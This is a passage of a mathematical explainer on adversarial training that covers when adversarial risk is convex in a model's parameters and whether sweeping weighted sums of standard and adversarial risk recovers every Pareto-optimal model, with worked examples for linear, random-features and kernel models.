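# When adversarial risk is convex, and whether weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal model

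## The two risks and the frontier between them

A machine-learning model that does well on ordinary inputs can do badly on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such alterations adversarial perturbations. The best-known examples are tiny changes to an image's pixels that can make a classifier name the wrong object. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) also lists malware that gets past a detector and voice commands that control a speech-recognition system but are inaudible to people. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to perturbed inputs instead of clean ones. It makes models more robust but often increases errors on clean inputs, although earlier work reviewed in the paper found that it can improve performance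 on clean inputs when training data are very scarce.

Each model has two risks, and lowering one may raise the other. Someone choosing a model would like to see all the best compromises between them. The common way to find these is to add the two risks with a weight on one, find the model with the smallest total, and repeat with different weights. A short argument about convexity is supposed to guarantee that this procedure finds essentially all the best compromises. Researchers have used the argument in some settings where it holds and in at least one where it doesn't.

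### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Collect a model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, in a vector $\theta$. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, a loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ measures how wrong the model's prediction is. A linear model multiplies each coordinate of the input by its own parameter and adds up the results, so its prediction is $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$, and the usual loss in regression is the squared error $(y-x^{\mathsf T}\theta)^2$. Standard risk is the expected loss on unperturbed data:

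$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The expectation is over the distribution that generates the data, not over a training sample. This matters because the trade-off at issue here would remain even with unlimited data and computing power.

Adversarial risk, $\mathsf{AR}(\theta)$, is the expected loss when an adversary who knows the model chooses the worst perturbation allowed. What the rules allow depends on a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation the adversary may make, and on how the rules measure size. A norm-bounded adversary may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm, a norm being a way of assigning lengths to vectors. The correct answer $y$ stays as it was:

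$$\mathsf{AR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\Big].$$

In an invented example, a linear model with $\theta=(3,4)$ predicts 7 for a data point with $x=(1,1)$ and $y=8$, so the squared error is 1. The adversary can add to $x$ any vector $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most 0.1. Because the prediction is already too low, the adversary increases the loss most by lowering the prediction as far as possible, which means moving $x$ in the direction opposite to $\theta$. The best move is $\delta=(-0.06,-0.08)$, which lowers the prediction to 6.5 and raises the squared error to 2.25.

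The damage depends on the choice of norm. Suppose the adversary may instead shift each coordinate by up to 0.1, which is a budget of 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Then the prediction can fall by $0.1\times(3+4)=0.7$, and the loss reaches 2.89. In the Euclidean case the prediction fell by $0.1\times 5$, where 5 is the Euclidean length of $\theta$. The multiplier in each case, 7 here and 5 in the Euclidean case, is the dual norm of $\theta$, which is the largest change that a perturbation of norm one can make to a linear prediction.

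A Wasserstein adversary works under a looser rule. It may move the whole data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of the cheapest plan for carrying one distribution onto another. Writing $P$ for the true distribution and $Q$ for the shifted one,

$$\mathsf{AR}(\theta)=\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

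where "sup" is the maximum, or the value the losses approach if no single $Q$ attains it. In the main results of Mehrabi and colleagues the cost of a plan is the square root of the average squared distance that the data travel, and changing a label costs infinitely much, so only the inputs move. The budget therefore caps a kind of average move. Nothing stops the adversary from spending more on some points than on others.

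The difference appears when we add a second, equally likely data point to the example, $x=(0,1)$ with $y=4$, which the model fits exactly. Standard risk is then the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. The Euclidean norm-bounded adversary with budget 0.1 raises the two losses to 2.25 and 0.25, so adversarial risk is 1.25. The Wasserstein adversary with the same budget can raise the risk further by leaving the second point alone and moving the first by about 0.141. This stays within budget because the average squared move is $(0.02+0)/2=0.01$, the square of 0.1. The first point's error grows to about 1.707 and its loss to 2.914, so the average loss is 1.457. This is the most the adversary can achieve. For squared error, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the closed formula $\big(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2$ for the worst-case risk, with the Euclidean norm, and it also gives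 1.457.

In general, as in this example, Wasserstein adversarial risk is at least as large as norm-bounded adversarial risk when both use the same $\varepsilon$ and the same norm. The two are equal if the Wasserstein distance is defined by the longest move instead of an average, because each point can then move at most $\varepsilon$, as in the norm-bounded case.

### Which models are worth having

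Adversarial risk is also never below standard risk, because an adversary can always choose to do nothing. Still, models can rank quite differently on the two risks. The table shows both risks for five invented models, and three ways of adding them up.

| Model | SR | AR | 0.2·SR + AR | SR + AR | 3·SR + AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 11.2 | 12 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
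| C | 3 | 7 | 7.6 | 10 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8.8 | 12 | 20 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 12 | 24 |

Model E's two risks are equal. The same is true of any model that always gives the same answer. Altering the input can't change that answer, so the model is perfectly robust, but it is of little use.

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model in the class has one risk lower and the other no higher. D is not Pareto-optimal, because C has both lower standard risk and lower adversarial risk. The other four models are Pareto-optimal, because standard risk rises and adversarial risk falls at each step from A to B to C to E. The frontier is the set of risk pairs that the Pareto-optimal models reach, which here are (1, 11), (2, 9.5), (3, 7) and (6, 6).

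With five models anyone can read the frontier off the table. A real class contains infinitely many models, and researchers need a procedure. The standard one minimises the weighted sum

$$\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+\mathsf{AR}(\theta),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

for many values of $\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ favours models that do well on clean data. At $\lambda=0$ only adversarial risk counts, and standard risk alone decides the matter only in the limit as $\lambda$ grows without bound. Whenever $\lambda$ is positive, the minimiser has to be Pareto-optimal, since any model that lowered one risk without raising the other would have a smaller sum.

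The last three columns of the table are such a sweep. Model E has the lowest weighted sum at $\lambda=0.2$, C at $\lambda=1$ and A at $\lambda=3$. No weight makes B the lowest, because its sum is below A's only if $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and below C's only if $\lambda$ is above 2.5. At $\lambda=2$, for example, A and C tie on 13 and B comes to 13.5. B is therefore an unsupported model, meaning that it is Pareto-optimal but minimises no weighted sum of the two risks.

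### The convexity argument

The argument for weighted sums is that models like B don't arise when both risks are convex. A convex function is one whose value at any mixture of two points is at most the same mixture of its values there. In symbols, for every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f\big(t\theta_1+(1-t)\theta_2\big)\le t f(\theta_1)+(1-t)f(\theta_2).$$

The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The squared error of a linear model is convex in $\theta$.

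Go back to the table and suppose that A and C belong to a class whose parameters can take any values, and that both risks are convex in those parameters. Average the parameters of A and C. Convexity with $t=\tfrac12$ guarantees that the new model has standard risk at most 2 and adversarial risk at most 9. But B has 2 and 9.5. So the new model matches or beats B on clean data and beats it under attack, and B was not Pareto-optimal after all. (The five models in the table escape this because a list of five separate models contains nothing halfway between A and C.)

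The full claim runs in this order:

1. Fix what the adversary does. The expected loss is then a convex function of $\theta$. Adversarial risk is the maximum of these functions over everything the adversary might do, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so $\mathsf{AR}$ is convex.
2. $\mathsf{SR}$ is convex too.
3. Therefore minimising $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}$ for every $\lambda\ge 0$ gives "(almost) all" Pareto-optimal models, where the "almost" allows for models at the two ends of the frontier that can require a weight of zero on one of the risks.

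Boyd and Vandenberghe state the last step for convex problems in general in their textbook *Convex Optimization*, with the "(almost)" in brackets. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) applied it to the two risks for linear regression with independent Gaussian input coordinates and an adversary bounded in the Euclidean norm. They noted that both risks are convex in $\theta$ and concluded that weighted sums yield "all" the Pareto-optimal points, omitting the "almost".

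Mehrabi and colleagues, again including Javanmard, restored the "(almost)" and extended the argument. They replaced the norm-bounded adversary with a Wasserstein one and allowed correlated inputs. They also moved beyond linear regression to classification with linear models, using zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and to regression with a random features model. This model is a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed, so its output is linear in the trained parameters.

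For the random features model, Mehrabi and colleagues repeat that adversarial risk is convex because maximisation preserves convexity. They then add a new condition, inferring that a simplified version of adversarial risk is also convex "for small values of ε (weak adversary)", and they minimise weighted sums of standard risk and this simplified version. They don't say how small $\varepsilon$ must be. The condition is strange because nothing in step 1 limits the budget. If maximisation preserves convexity, it does so whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or 100. Either the condition is unnecessary or it is needed because of some difficulty that the three steps leave out.

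Weighted sums of the two risks also appear in other papers, so the question of what such sums can find applies beyond one pair of papers. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) consider one for classifiers, with the weight on adversarial risk instead of standard risk. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) contains a version for linear regression under attacks in general norms that replaces adversarial risk with a more tractable substitute.

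### What goes wrong if the claim fails

Suppose the claim fails for some class of models and the sweep returns only A, C and E. An engineer who can tolerate a standard risk of at most 2 would then choose A and accept an adversarial risk of 11, even though model B meets the same requirement with an adversarial risk of 9.5. By missing B, the sweep makes robustness appear to require a larger increase in standard risk than it does.

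Joining the dots with straight lines doesn't fix this. The line from A to C passes through (2, 9), which suggests a better compromise than any of the five models offers. An engineer who trusts the line will be too optimistic, rather than too pessimistic as with the dots alone.

Missing part of the frontier would also be a problem for theory. Javanmard and colleagues present their frontier as a limit on what any algorithm can achieve, even with infinite data and computing power. The curve is such a limit only if no attainable model lies on the better side of it. In linear regression, showing this requires the convexity argument or another proof that the sweep misses no part of the frontier.

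### Three separate questions

"Convex" can describe the risks or the frontier, and neither kind of convexity determines whether the risk values can be calculated. The three-step claim confuses these three questions, and it's easy to answer one and think you've answered another.

Whether adversarial risk $\mathsf{AR}$ is convex in the parameters $\theta$ depends on the loss and on how the model's output varies with $\theta$. Convexity is much easier to establish when the output is linear in the trained parameters, as it is for linear models and random features models but not for neural networks in which all layers are trained.

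Whether the frontier is convex depends only on the risk pairs, not on the parameters. Consider the region containing every pair that some model reaches and every pair that is worse than one of those. The frontier is convex if this region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In the table, the line from A to C leaves the region, passing below B. *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) gives the standard theorem that if the region is convex, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point, provided that one of the weights may be zero. Convex risks are enough to make the region convex, but they aren't necessary. For example, let a model have one parameter $\theta$ and standard risk $(\theta-1)^2$, which is convex. Now write $\theta=u^3$ and treat $u$ as the parameter.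 The models and their two risks are the same as before, so the frontier is too, but $(u^3-1)^2$ is not a convex function of $u$. Showing that a risk isn't convex in the parameters therefore doesn't show that a weighted sum will miss any Pareto-optimal point.

Adversarial risk can be hard to compute because its definition contains a maximum over everything the adversary might do. For a linear model with squared error, the dual norm gives this maximum, as in the example with $\theta=(3,4)$. For larger models, finding it is a serious obstacle. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, name the difficulty of obtaining worst-case perturbations as the first of two fundamental challenges for adversarial training. A search that misses the worst perturbation underestimates the risk.

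Mehrabi and colleagues handle the problem for the random features model by using a first-order approximation of adversarial risk, which is standard risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the rate at which adversarial risk grows at $\varepsilon=0$. They use the term "weak adversary" for this simplified version. An approximation to a convex function need not be convex, however small the error, so a proof that $\mathsf{AR}$ is convex doesn't establish that the function they minimised is convex too.

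## Checking whether adversarial risk is convex in the parameters

For linear models and random features models with squared error, the exact adversarial risk is convex for any budget $\varepsilon$. The proof is standard, and Mehrabi and colleagues give it in a single parenthesis. It deserves more space because each line depends on an assumption that can fail, and none of the assumptions concerns the size of $\varepsilon$.

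### The proof, line by line

For a linear model with squared error and a norm-bounded adversary, the loss at a fixed data point $(x,y)$ and a fixed perturbation $\delta$ is convex in the parameters $\theta$. This is because the error $y-(x+\delta)^{\mathsf T}\theta$ is affine in $\theta$ (a constant plus a weighted sum of the parameters), and the square of an affine function is convex.

Now let the adversary choose. Write $M(\theta)$ for the largest loss it can cause at this data point, and let $\delta^\star$ be the worst perturbation for a mixture $\theta_t=t\theta_1+(1-t)\theta_2$ of two models. Then

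$$M(\theta_t)=\ell(\theta_t;(x+\delta^\star,y))\le t\,\ell(\theta_1;(x+\delta^\star,y))+(1-t)\,\ell(\theta_2;(x+\delta^\star,y))\le t\,M(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,M(\theta_2).$$

The first inequality follows from convexity in the parameters for a fixed perturbation. The second holds because $\delta^\star$ is also available to the adversary against $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so the loss it causes for each model is at most that model's worst-case loss.

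The inequality holds at every data point, so it also holds for the average over the data, which means $\mathsf{AR}$ is convex.

In this argument, the budget $\varepsilon$ only determines which perturbations are on the adversary's list. A longer list can make $M$ larger, but both inequalities hold for a list of any length. At $\varepsilon=0$ the list contains only the zero perturbation and adversarial risk becomes standard risk, so the same proof covers $\mathsf{SR}$. The weighted sum $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}$ is therefore convex for any $\lambda\ge 0$.

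A Wasserstein adversary chooses a whole distribution $Q$ rather than a perturbation of each point. For a fixed $Q$, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_Q[(y-x^{\mathsf T}\theta)^2]$ is an average of convex functions of $\theta$, so it is convex. The adversarial risk is the largest of these expected losses over all $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution. Since that set of distributions does not depend on $\theta$, the risk is also convex in $\theta$. Mehrabi and colleagues make this argument in a parenthesis, with no condition on the budget $\varepsilon$.

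For a finite sample of $n$ points, we can see the same thing more concretely. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that the Wasserstein adversary in effect divides its budget into one allowance per data point, with a cap on their combined size. It then attacks each point as a norm-bounded adversary with that allowance would. In the two-point example of the previous section, the allowances are about 0.141 and 0. For any fixed division of the budget, the average loss is convex in $\theta$. The adversary picks the worst division from a set that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the worst-case average loss is also convex.

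The Wasserstein case also requires checking that the risk is finite. Stefansson and colleagues exclude Wasserstein distances of order below 2 because the worst-case squared error is then infinite. A short calculation, worked out here for order 1, shows why. Order 1 limits the average distance the data travel. Suppose the adversary moves a fraction $1/k$ of the data by a distance $k\varepsilon$, so that the average is exactly $\varepsilon$. The squared error on the moved data grows roughly like $k^2\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, where $\|\theta\|_*$ is the dual norm. The moved data therefore contribute about $k\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$ to the average error, which grows without bound as $k$ increases. Under order 2, the adversary could move the same fraction only $\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon$, and the contribution would stay near $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. A risk that is infinite for every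 model except $\theta=0$ is technically convex, but there is no frontier to trace.

### Four things to check

The proof goes through for any model, loss and adversary that meet four conditions:

1. The loss is a convex function of the prediction.
2. For any fixed input, the prediction is affine in the parameters.
3. The set of perturbations open to the adversary doesn't depend on the parameters.
4. The adversary maximises the same loss that the risk averages.

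Together, the conditions on the loss and the prediction make the loss convex in the parameters for any fixed perturbation. The conditions on the adversary ensure that $\delta^\star$ is also allowed against $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and that the loss it causes for each is at most that model's worst-case loss. The set of allowed perturbations may differ between data points, as long as it doesn't depend on the model.

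Adversarial risk may still be convex when one of the conditions fails, but showing that needs a different proof. Examples of cases that fail a condition are zero-one error, which isn't convex in the prediction, and a network with trained hidden layers, whose output isn't affine in its parameters.

Linear regression with squared error meets all four, and so does logistic regression with labels $y=\pm1$ and loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\,x^{\mathsf T}\theta))$. The logistic loss is convex in the prediction $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$, and it falls as the prediction moves further to the correct side of zero.

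The exact adversarial risk is convex in $\theta$ at every budget for random features models, the setting in which Mehrabi and colleagues introduced the term "weak adversary". The prediction is $\phi(x)^{\mathsf T}\theta$, where the features $\phi(x)$ are the outputs of the fixed first layer. A perturbation $\delta$ passes through $\phi$, so the prediction can vary with $\delta$ in a very complicated way, but the proof does not depend on how. For any fixed $\delta$, $\phi(x+\delta)$ is a fixed vector, so the prediction is linear in $\theta$.

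A tiny network, invented for the purpose, makes this easier to believe. It has a single input and two features, $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, so it predicts $\theta_1x$ for positive $x$ and $-\theta_2x$ for negative $x$. Take the data point $x=0$, $y=1$ and let the adversary move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Its best move is to go all the way up, go all the way down or stay put, depending on the parameters, and the worst-case loss is

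$$\max\big\{1,\ (1-\varepsilon\theta_1)^2,\ (1-\varepsilon\theta_2)^2\big\}.$$

The loss is convex in the parameters because it is the maximum of three convex functions. This holds even though the prediction has a kink at the data point and the adversary's choice jumps as the parameters change.

Two recent papers disagree about whether adversarial risk is convex for kernel machines, which are close relatives of this model. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. A fixed function called the kernel measures similarity, and the weights are the parameters. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, observe that the worst-case squared loss is a maximum of convex functions and hence convex. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call adversarial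 training of kernel machines "a challenging non-convex problem". Ribeiro and colleagues are right about the exact objective, because a fixed kernel, a convex loss and a norm-bounded adversary meet all four conditions. Yadav and colleagues' argument is about a linearised objective for small $\varepsilon$, which they say may be non-convex. They derive it from the exact objective and then replace it with a convex upper bound.

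The checklist takes for granted that any mixture of two permitted models is also permitted. Convexity helps only if this holds, because it is a property of how a function behaves at mixtures. The assumption fails in their treatment of problems with more than two classes. The upper bound is again convex, but they search only among solutions in which certain coefficients are products of two unknown vectors, and the average of two such products is generally not another such product.

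### Closed forms for norm-bounded attacks

For linear models one can also carry out the maximisation by hand. An attack changes the prediction by $\delta^{\mathsf T}\theta$. As $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$, this change takes every value between $-\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm. In regression, the adversary does best to push the prediction as far as possible away from the correct answer, whichever side it is already on. That adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ to the size of the error:

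$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^{\mathsf T}\theta\big)^2=\big(|y-x^{\mathsf T}\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

Ribeiro and Schön (2022) prove this for every $\ell_p$ norm in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. They credit earlier authors, including Javanmard and colleagues, with versions for the Euclidean norm. The formula agrees with the losses worked out in the previous section for the Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

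In logistic regression the direction of attack depends only on the label. The loss falls as the margin $y\,x^{\mathsf T}\theta$ rises, so the adversary lowers the margin by the full $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(x+\delta)^{\mathsf T}\theta}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,x^{\mathsf T}\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*}\big).$$

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to any smooth convex loss that never increases with the margin. With $\theta=(3,4)$, an input $x=(0.2,0.1)$ and the label $y=1$, the margin is 1 and the clean loss is 0.313. A Euclidean attack with budget 0.1 cuts the margin to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with the same budget cuts the margin to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.554.

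The closed forms give a second proof of convexity, which Ribeiro and Schön use for squared error. Any norm is convex by the triangle inequality, and so is the absolute value of an affine function, so $|y-x^{\mathsf T}\theta|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ is convex. Its square is also convex, because the expression is never negative, squaring is convex and increasing on non-negative numbers, and a convex increasing function of a convex function is convex. Averaging over the data preserves convexity. The same argument works for the logistic formula, because $\log(1+e^u)$ is convex and increasing in $u$ and the exponent is a convex function of $\theta$.

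This proof is less general, since it needs a formula that random features models usually don't have. But it shows that convexity in the linear case depends on the norm having a plus sign. The argument would fail with a minus sign, which some attackers do produce.

### Origins in robust optimisation

The link between worst-case data and a norm of the parameters is older than adversarial training. It comes from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst case of uncertain data. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) lists El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) among the first to establish such a link for learning problems. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) records the version for least squares. Stack the $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the answers in a vector $b$, and let the adversary add to $A$ any matrix $\Delta$ whose squared entries sum to at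 most $\gamma^2$. Then

$$\max_{\Delta}\|(A+\Delta)\theta-b\|_2=\|A\theta-b\|_2+\gamma\|\theta\|_2.$$

This adversary is more familiar than it looks. Set $\gamma=\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, and the constraint limits the average squared move of the data points to $\varepsilon^2$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $n$ then gives the formula that the previous section quoted for the Wasserstein adversary, applied to the sample. (The translation is worked out here and doesn't come from either of those papers.)

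Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found a counterpart for classification. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for a margin above 1 and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. Training usually minimizes the total loss plus a penalty, which is $c$ times the norm of the parameters. Xu and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to training without the penalty against an adversary who may divide a total perturbation of $c$ among the training points, with each point's share measured in the dual norm.

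An adversary with a total perturbation budget of $c$ can add at most $c\|\theta\|$ to the total hinge loss, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. It can add exactly that amount by using the whole budget on a single point whose margin is already below 1. If every point has a margin above 1, the adversary must use part of its budget to lower a margin to 1, which adds no loss, so the adversarial and norm-regularized objectives differ for that model.

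So people had been minimising convex worst-case losses for years under the name of regularisation. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey of the field, gives the lasso as another example. The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, and Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed that it also solves a robust optimisation problem.

### Training with the convex objective

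Convexity matters in practice because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a solver can't get stuck at a worse one. Ribeiro and Schön could obtain the adversarially trained model by entering the closed form for squared error into CVXPY, a general-purpose package for convex problems. However, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) describes the optimisation, "while convex", as "still quite inefficient", and calls for tailored solvers.

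Ribeiro and colleagues built them in 2024. Their method for regression rests on an identity for the square of a sum. For positive $a$ and $b$,

$$(a+b)^2=\min_{\eta_0+\eta_1=1}\ \frac{a^2}{\eta_0}+\frac{b^2}{\eta_1},\qquad \eta_0,\eta_1>0.$$

If $a$ is the size of the error at a data point and $b$ is the term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, then the squared adversarial error $(a+b)^2$ is the minimum of $a^2/\eta_0+b^2/\eta_1$ over positive splits with $\eta_0+\eta_1=1$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the best split is $\eta_0=\tfrac23$ and $\eta_1=\tfrac13$, which gives $1.5+0.75=2.25$. For fixed splits and a Euclidean attack, the problem is a weighted ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$, which has an explicit solution. The solver alternates between updating the splits and solving the regression. For classification, replacing the norm with an extra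 variable that must be at least as large removes the kink in the objective and lets ordinary gradient methods converge quickly.

They tested the regression solver by predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their whole genomes. It finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. The model explained about 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, but the ranges overlap heavily. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) has since reused the solver as one step of a larger algorithm.

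These solvers minimise adversarial risk alone, which is the weighted sum at $\lambda=0$. This report extends the regression solver to other values of $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ times the squared error changes only the weight on each data point's squared error, from $1/\eta_0$ to $\lambda+1/\eta_0$, so each round is still a weighted ridge regression.

Kernel machines are harder to check because the worst perturbation of the input has no general formula. Ribeiro and colleagues instead let the adversary perturb the features $\phi(x)$. The model is linear in its features, so the closed form for squared error applies again, with the kernel's own norm in place of the dual norm. They prove that the risk under the feature attack is at least as high as under any input attack that moves the features no further than the budget allows. Minimising the feature-attack risk therefore minimises an upper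 bound on the input-attack risk. However, the two risks differ, so a model that is Pareto-optimal for standard risk and feature-attack risk need not be Pareto-optimal for standard risk and input-attack risk.

### Attackers who don't maximise the loss

Convexity can vanish with the simplest imaginable model if the attacker plays badly. Take a single parameter $\theta$, the data point $x=0$ and $y=1$, and squared error. Suppose that the attacker always plays $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, which raises the prediction as far as possible. The prediction becomes $\varepsilon|\theta|$ and the loss is

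$$(1-\varepsilon|\theta|)^2.$$

This is 0 at $\theta=1/\varepsilon$ and at $\theta=-1/\varepsilon$, but 1 halfway between them, so it isn't convex. The worst-case perturbation moves in the opposite direction and gives $(1+\varepsilon|\theta|)^2$, which is convex. Three of the four conditions hold here, but the adversary doesn't maximise the loss. The second inequality in the proof therefore fails, because this attacker's perturbation may produce a lower loss at $\theta_1$ than $\delta^\star$ would.

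The loss is nonconvex for every positive budget $\varepsilon$, however small, because it has an upward-pointing kink at $\theta=0$, which a convex function can't have.

The example matters because in practice a search algorithm often replaces the exact adversary and may return a poor perturbation that changes with the model. Some weak attacks still preserve convexity, though. If the attacker tries the same ten perturbations on every model and keeps the most damaging one, the measured loss understates the risk but remains convex, because it is a maximum over a fixed list.

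Trouble can also start with the rules of the game, when the perturbations on offer depend on the model. Keep the same data point, set $\varepsilon=1$, and add a monitor that blocks any input that would shift the prediction by more than 1. The adversary can now shift the prediction by $|\theta|$ or by 1, whichever is smaller. The worst-case loss is 1 at $\theta=0$ and 4 at both $\theta=1$ and $\theta=2$. Convexity would require at most 2.5 at $\theta=1$, the average of the values at 0 and 2. This adversary is doing its best, but the monitor has made its options depend on $\theta$. (Dependence of this kind removes the guarantee without always destroying convexity. An adversary whose budget equals $|\theta|$ produces the loss $(1+\theta^2)^2$, which is convex.)

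People who alter their own data usually want a particular outcome, such as getting a loan or getting an email through, rather than to maximise anyone's loss. Strategic classification studies such cases. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) model agents who know the classifier and change their features to get a higher score, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. They warn that a loss that is convex for fixed features may not be convex once agents choose their features in response to the model. They show that logistic and hinge loss are still convex if only agents with the label $-1$, such as spammers, respond strategically, and if the cost is a convex function of the change in features alone, is positive for any real change, and scales with the change to a power greater than one. Squared Euclidean distance meets these conditions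 on the cost.

Taking half the squared distance as the cost of moving makes it easy to see why it matters who moves. An agent with features $x$ then does best by moving to $x+\theta$, which raises its score from $x^{\mathsf T}\theta$ to $x^{\mathsf T}\theta+\|\theta\|_2^2$. For a spammer, the logistic loss becomes $\log(1+\exp(x^{\mathsf T}\theta+\|\theta\|_2^2))$, which is convex in $\theta$. The squared norm has a plus sign because a higher score for a spammer is bad for the classifier. The spammer still isn't maximising the loss, since it also cares about its costs.

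If an honest sender with the label $+1$ does the same, the loss becomes $\log(1+\exp(-x^{\mathsf T}\theta-\|\theta\|_2^2))$. With one parameter and $x=0$, this is 0.693 at $\theta=0$ and 0.018 at $\theta=\pm2$, so it isn't convex. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that honest senders don't change their features. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) has the same sign change in its version of the hinge loss, where the norm term raises or lowers the loss depending on what the agent wants.

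*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) offers a repair, which is to add a penalty on the dual norm of the parameters. With a large enough penalty the strategic hinge loss is guaranteed to be convex, and the penalty needed grows with the share of positive examples. The algebra is simple for a single example whose hinge loss contains the troublesome minus sign. If $a$ is affine in $\theta$ and $c$ is a positive constant, then

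$$\max(0,\ a-c\|\theta\|_*)+c\|\theta\|_*=\max(c\|\theta\|_*,\ a),$$

and the right-hand side is a maximum of two convex functions. The price is that the penalty is now part of the objective. Someone who sweeps the weights with it in place is no longer minimising a weighted sum of the two risks, and the models that come out need not lie on the frontier.

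## What a weighted sum finds and what it leaves out

For linear and random features models with squared error, both risks are convex at every budget. The last step is to show that, when both risks are convex, weighted sums find almost every Pareto-optimal model. Javanmard and colleagues attribute this step to "standard results", and Boyd and Vandenberghe cover it in section 4.7 of their textbook. The proof is short and shows exactly which models are the exceptions.

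### A supporting line at every frontier point

Plot each model as a point, with standard risk on the horizontal axis and adversarial risk on the vertical axis. Let $G$ be the set of all pairs that some model reaches or beats:

$$G=\{(s,a):\ \mathsf{SR}(\theta)\le s\ \text{and}\ \mathsf{AR}(\theta)\le a\ \text{for some permitted }\theta\}.$$

If both risks are convex and every mixture of permitted models is permitted, then $G$ is convex. To see this, take two pairs $(s_1,a_1)$ and $(s_2,a_2)$ in $G$, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be models that reach or beat them. The mixture $\theta_t=t\theta_1+(1-t)\theta_2$ satisfies

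$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta_t)\le t\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta_2)\le t s_1+(1-t)s_2,$$

and the same holds for adversarial risk. So $\theta_t$ reaches or beats the mixed pair, which therefore belongs to $G$. The words "or beats" are needed here. With a single parameter, the pairs that models actually reach form a curve, and a curve that bends is not a convex set.

Now take a Pareto-optimal model $\theta^*$ with risks $(s^*,a^*)$. No pair in $G$ is smaller in both coordinates, because a model that reached or beat such a pair would have both risks below those of $\theta^*$. So $G$ does not overlap the quadrant strictly below and to the left of $(s^*,a^*)$. The quadrant is convex too, and a straight line can separate any two convex sets in the plane that don't overlap. The line must pass through $(s^*,a^*)$, which belongs to $G$ and is also the corner of the quadrant. In symbols,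 there are numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$, not both zero, such that

$$w_1 s+w_2 a\ \ge\ w_1 s^*+w_2 a^*\qquad\text{for every }(s,a)\text{ in }G.$$

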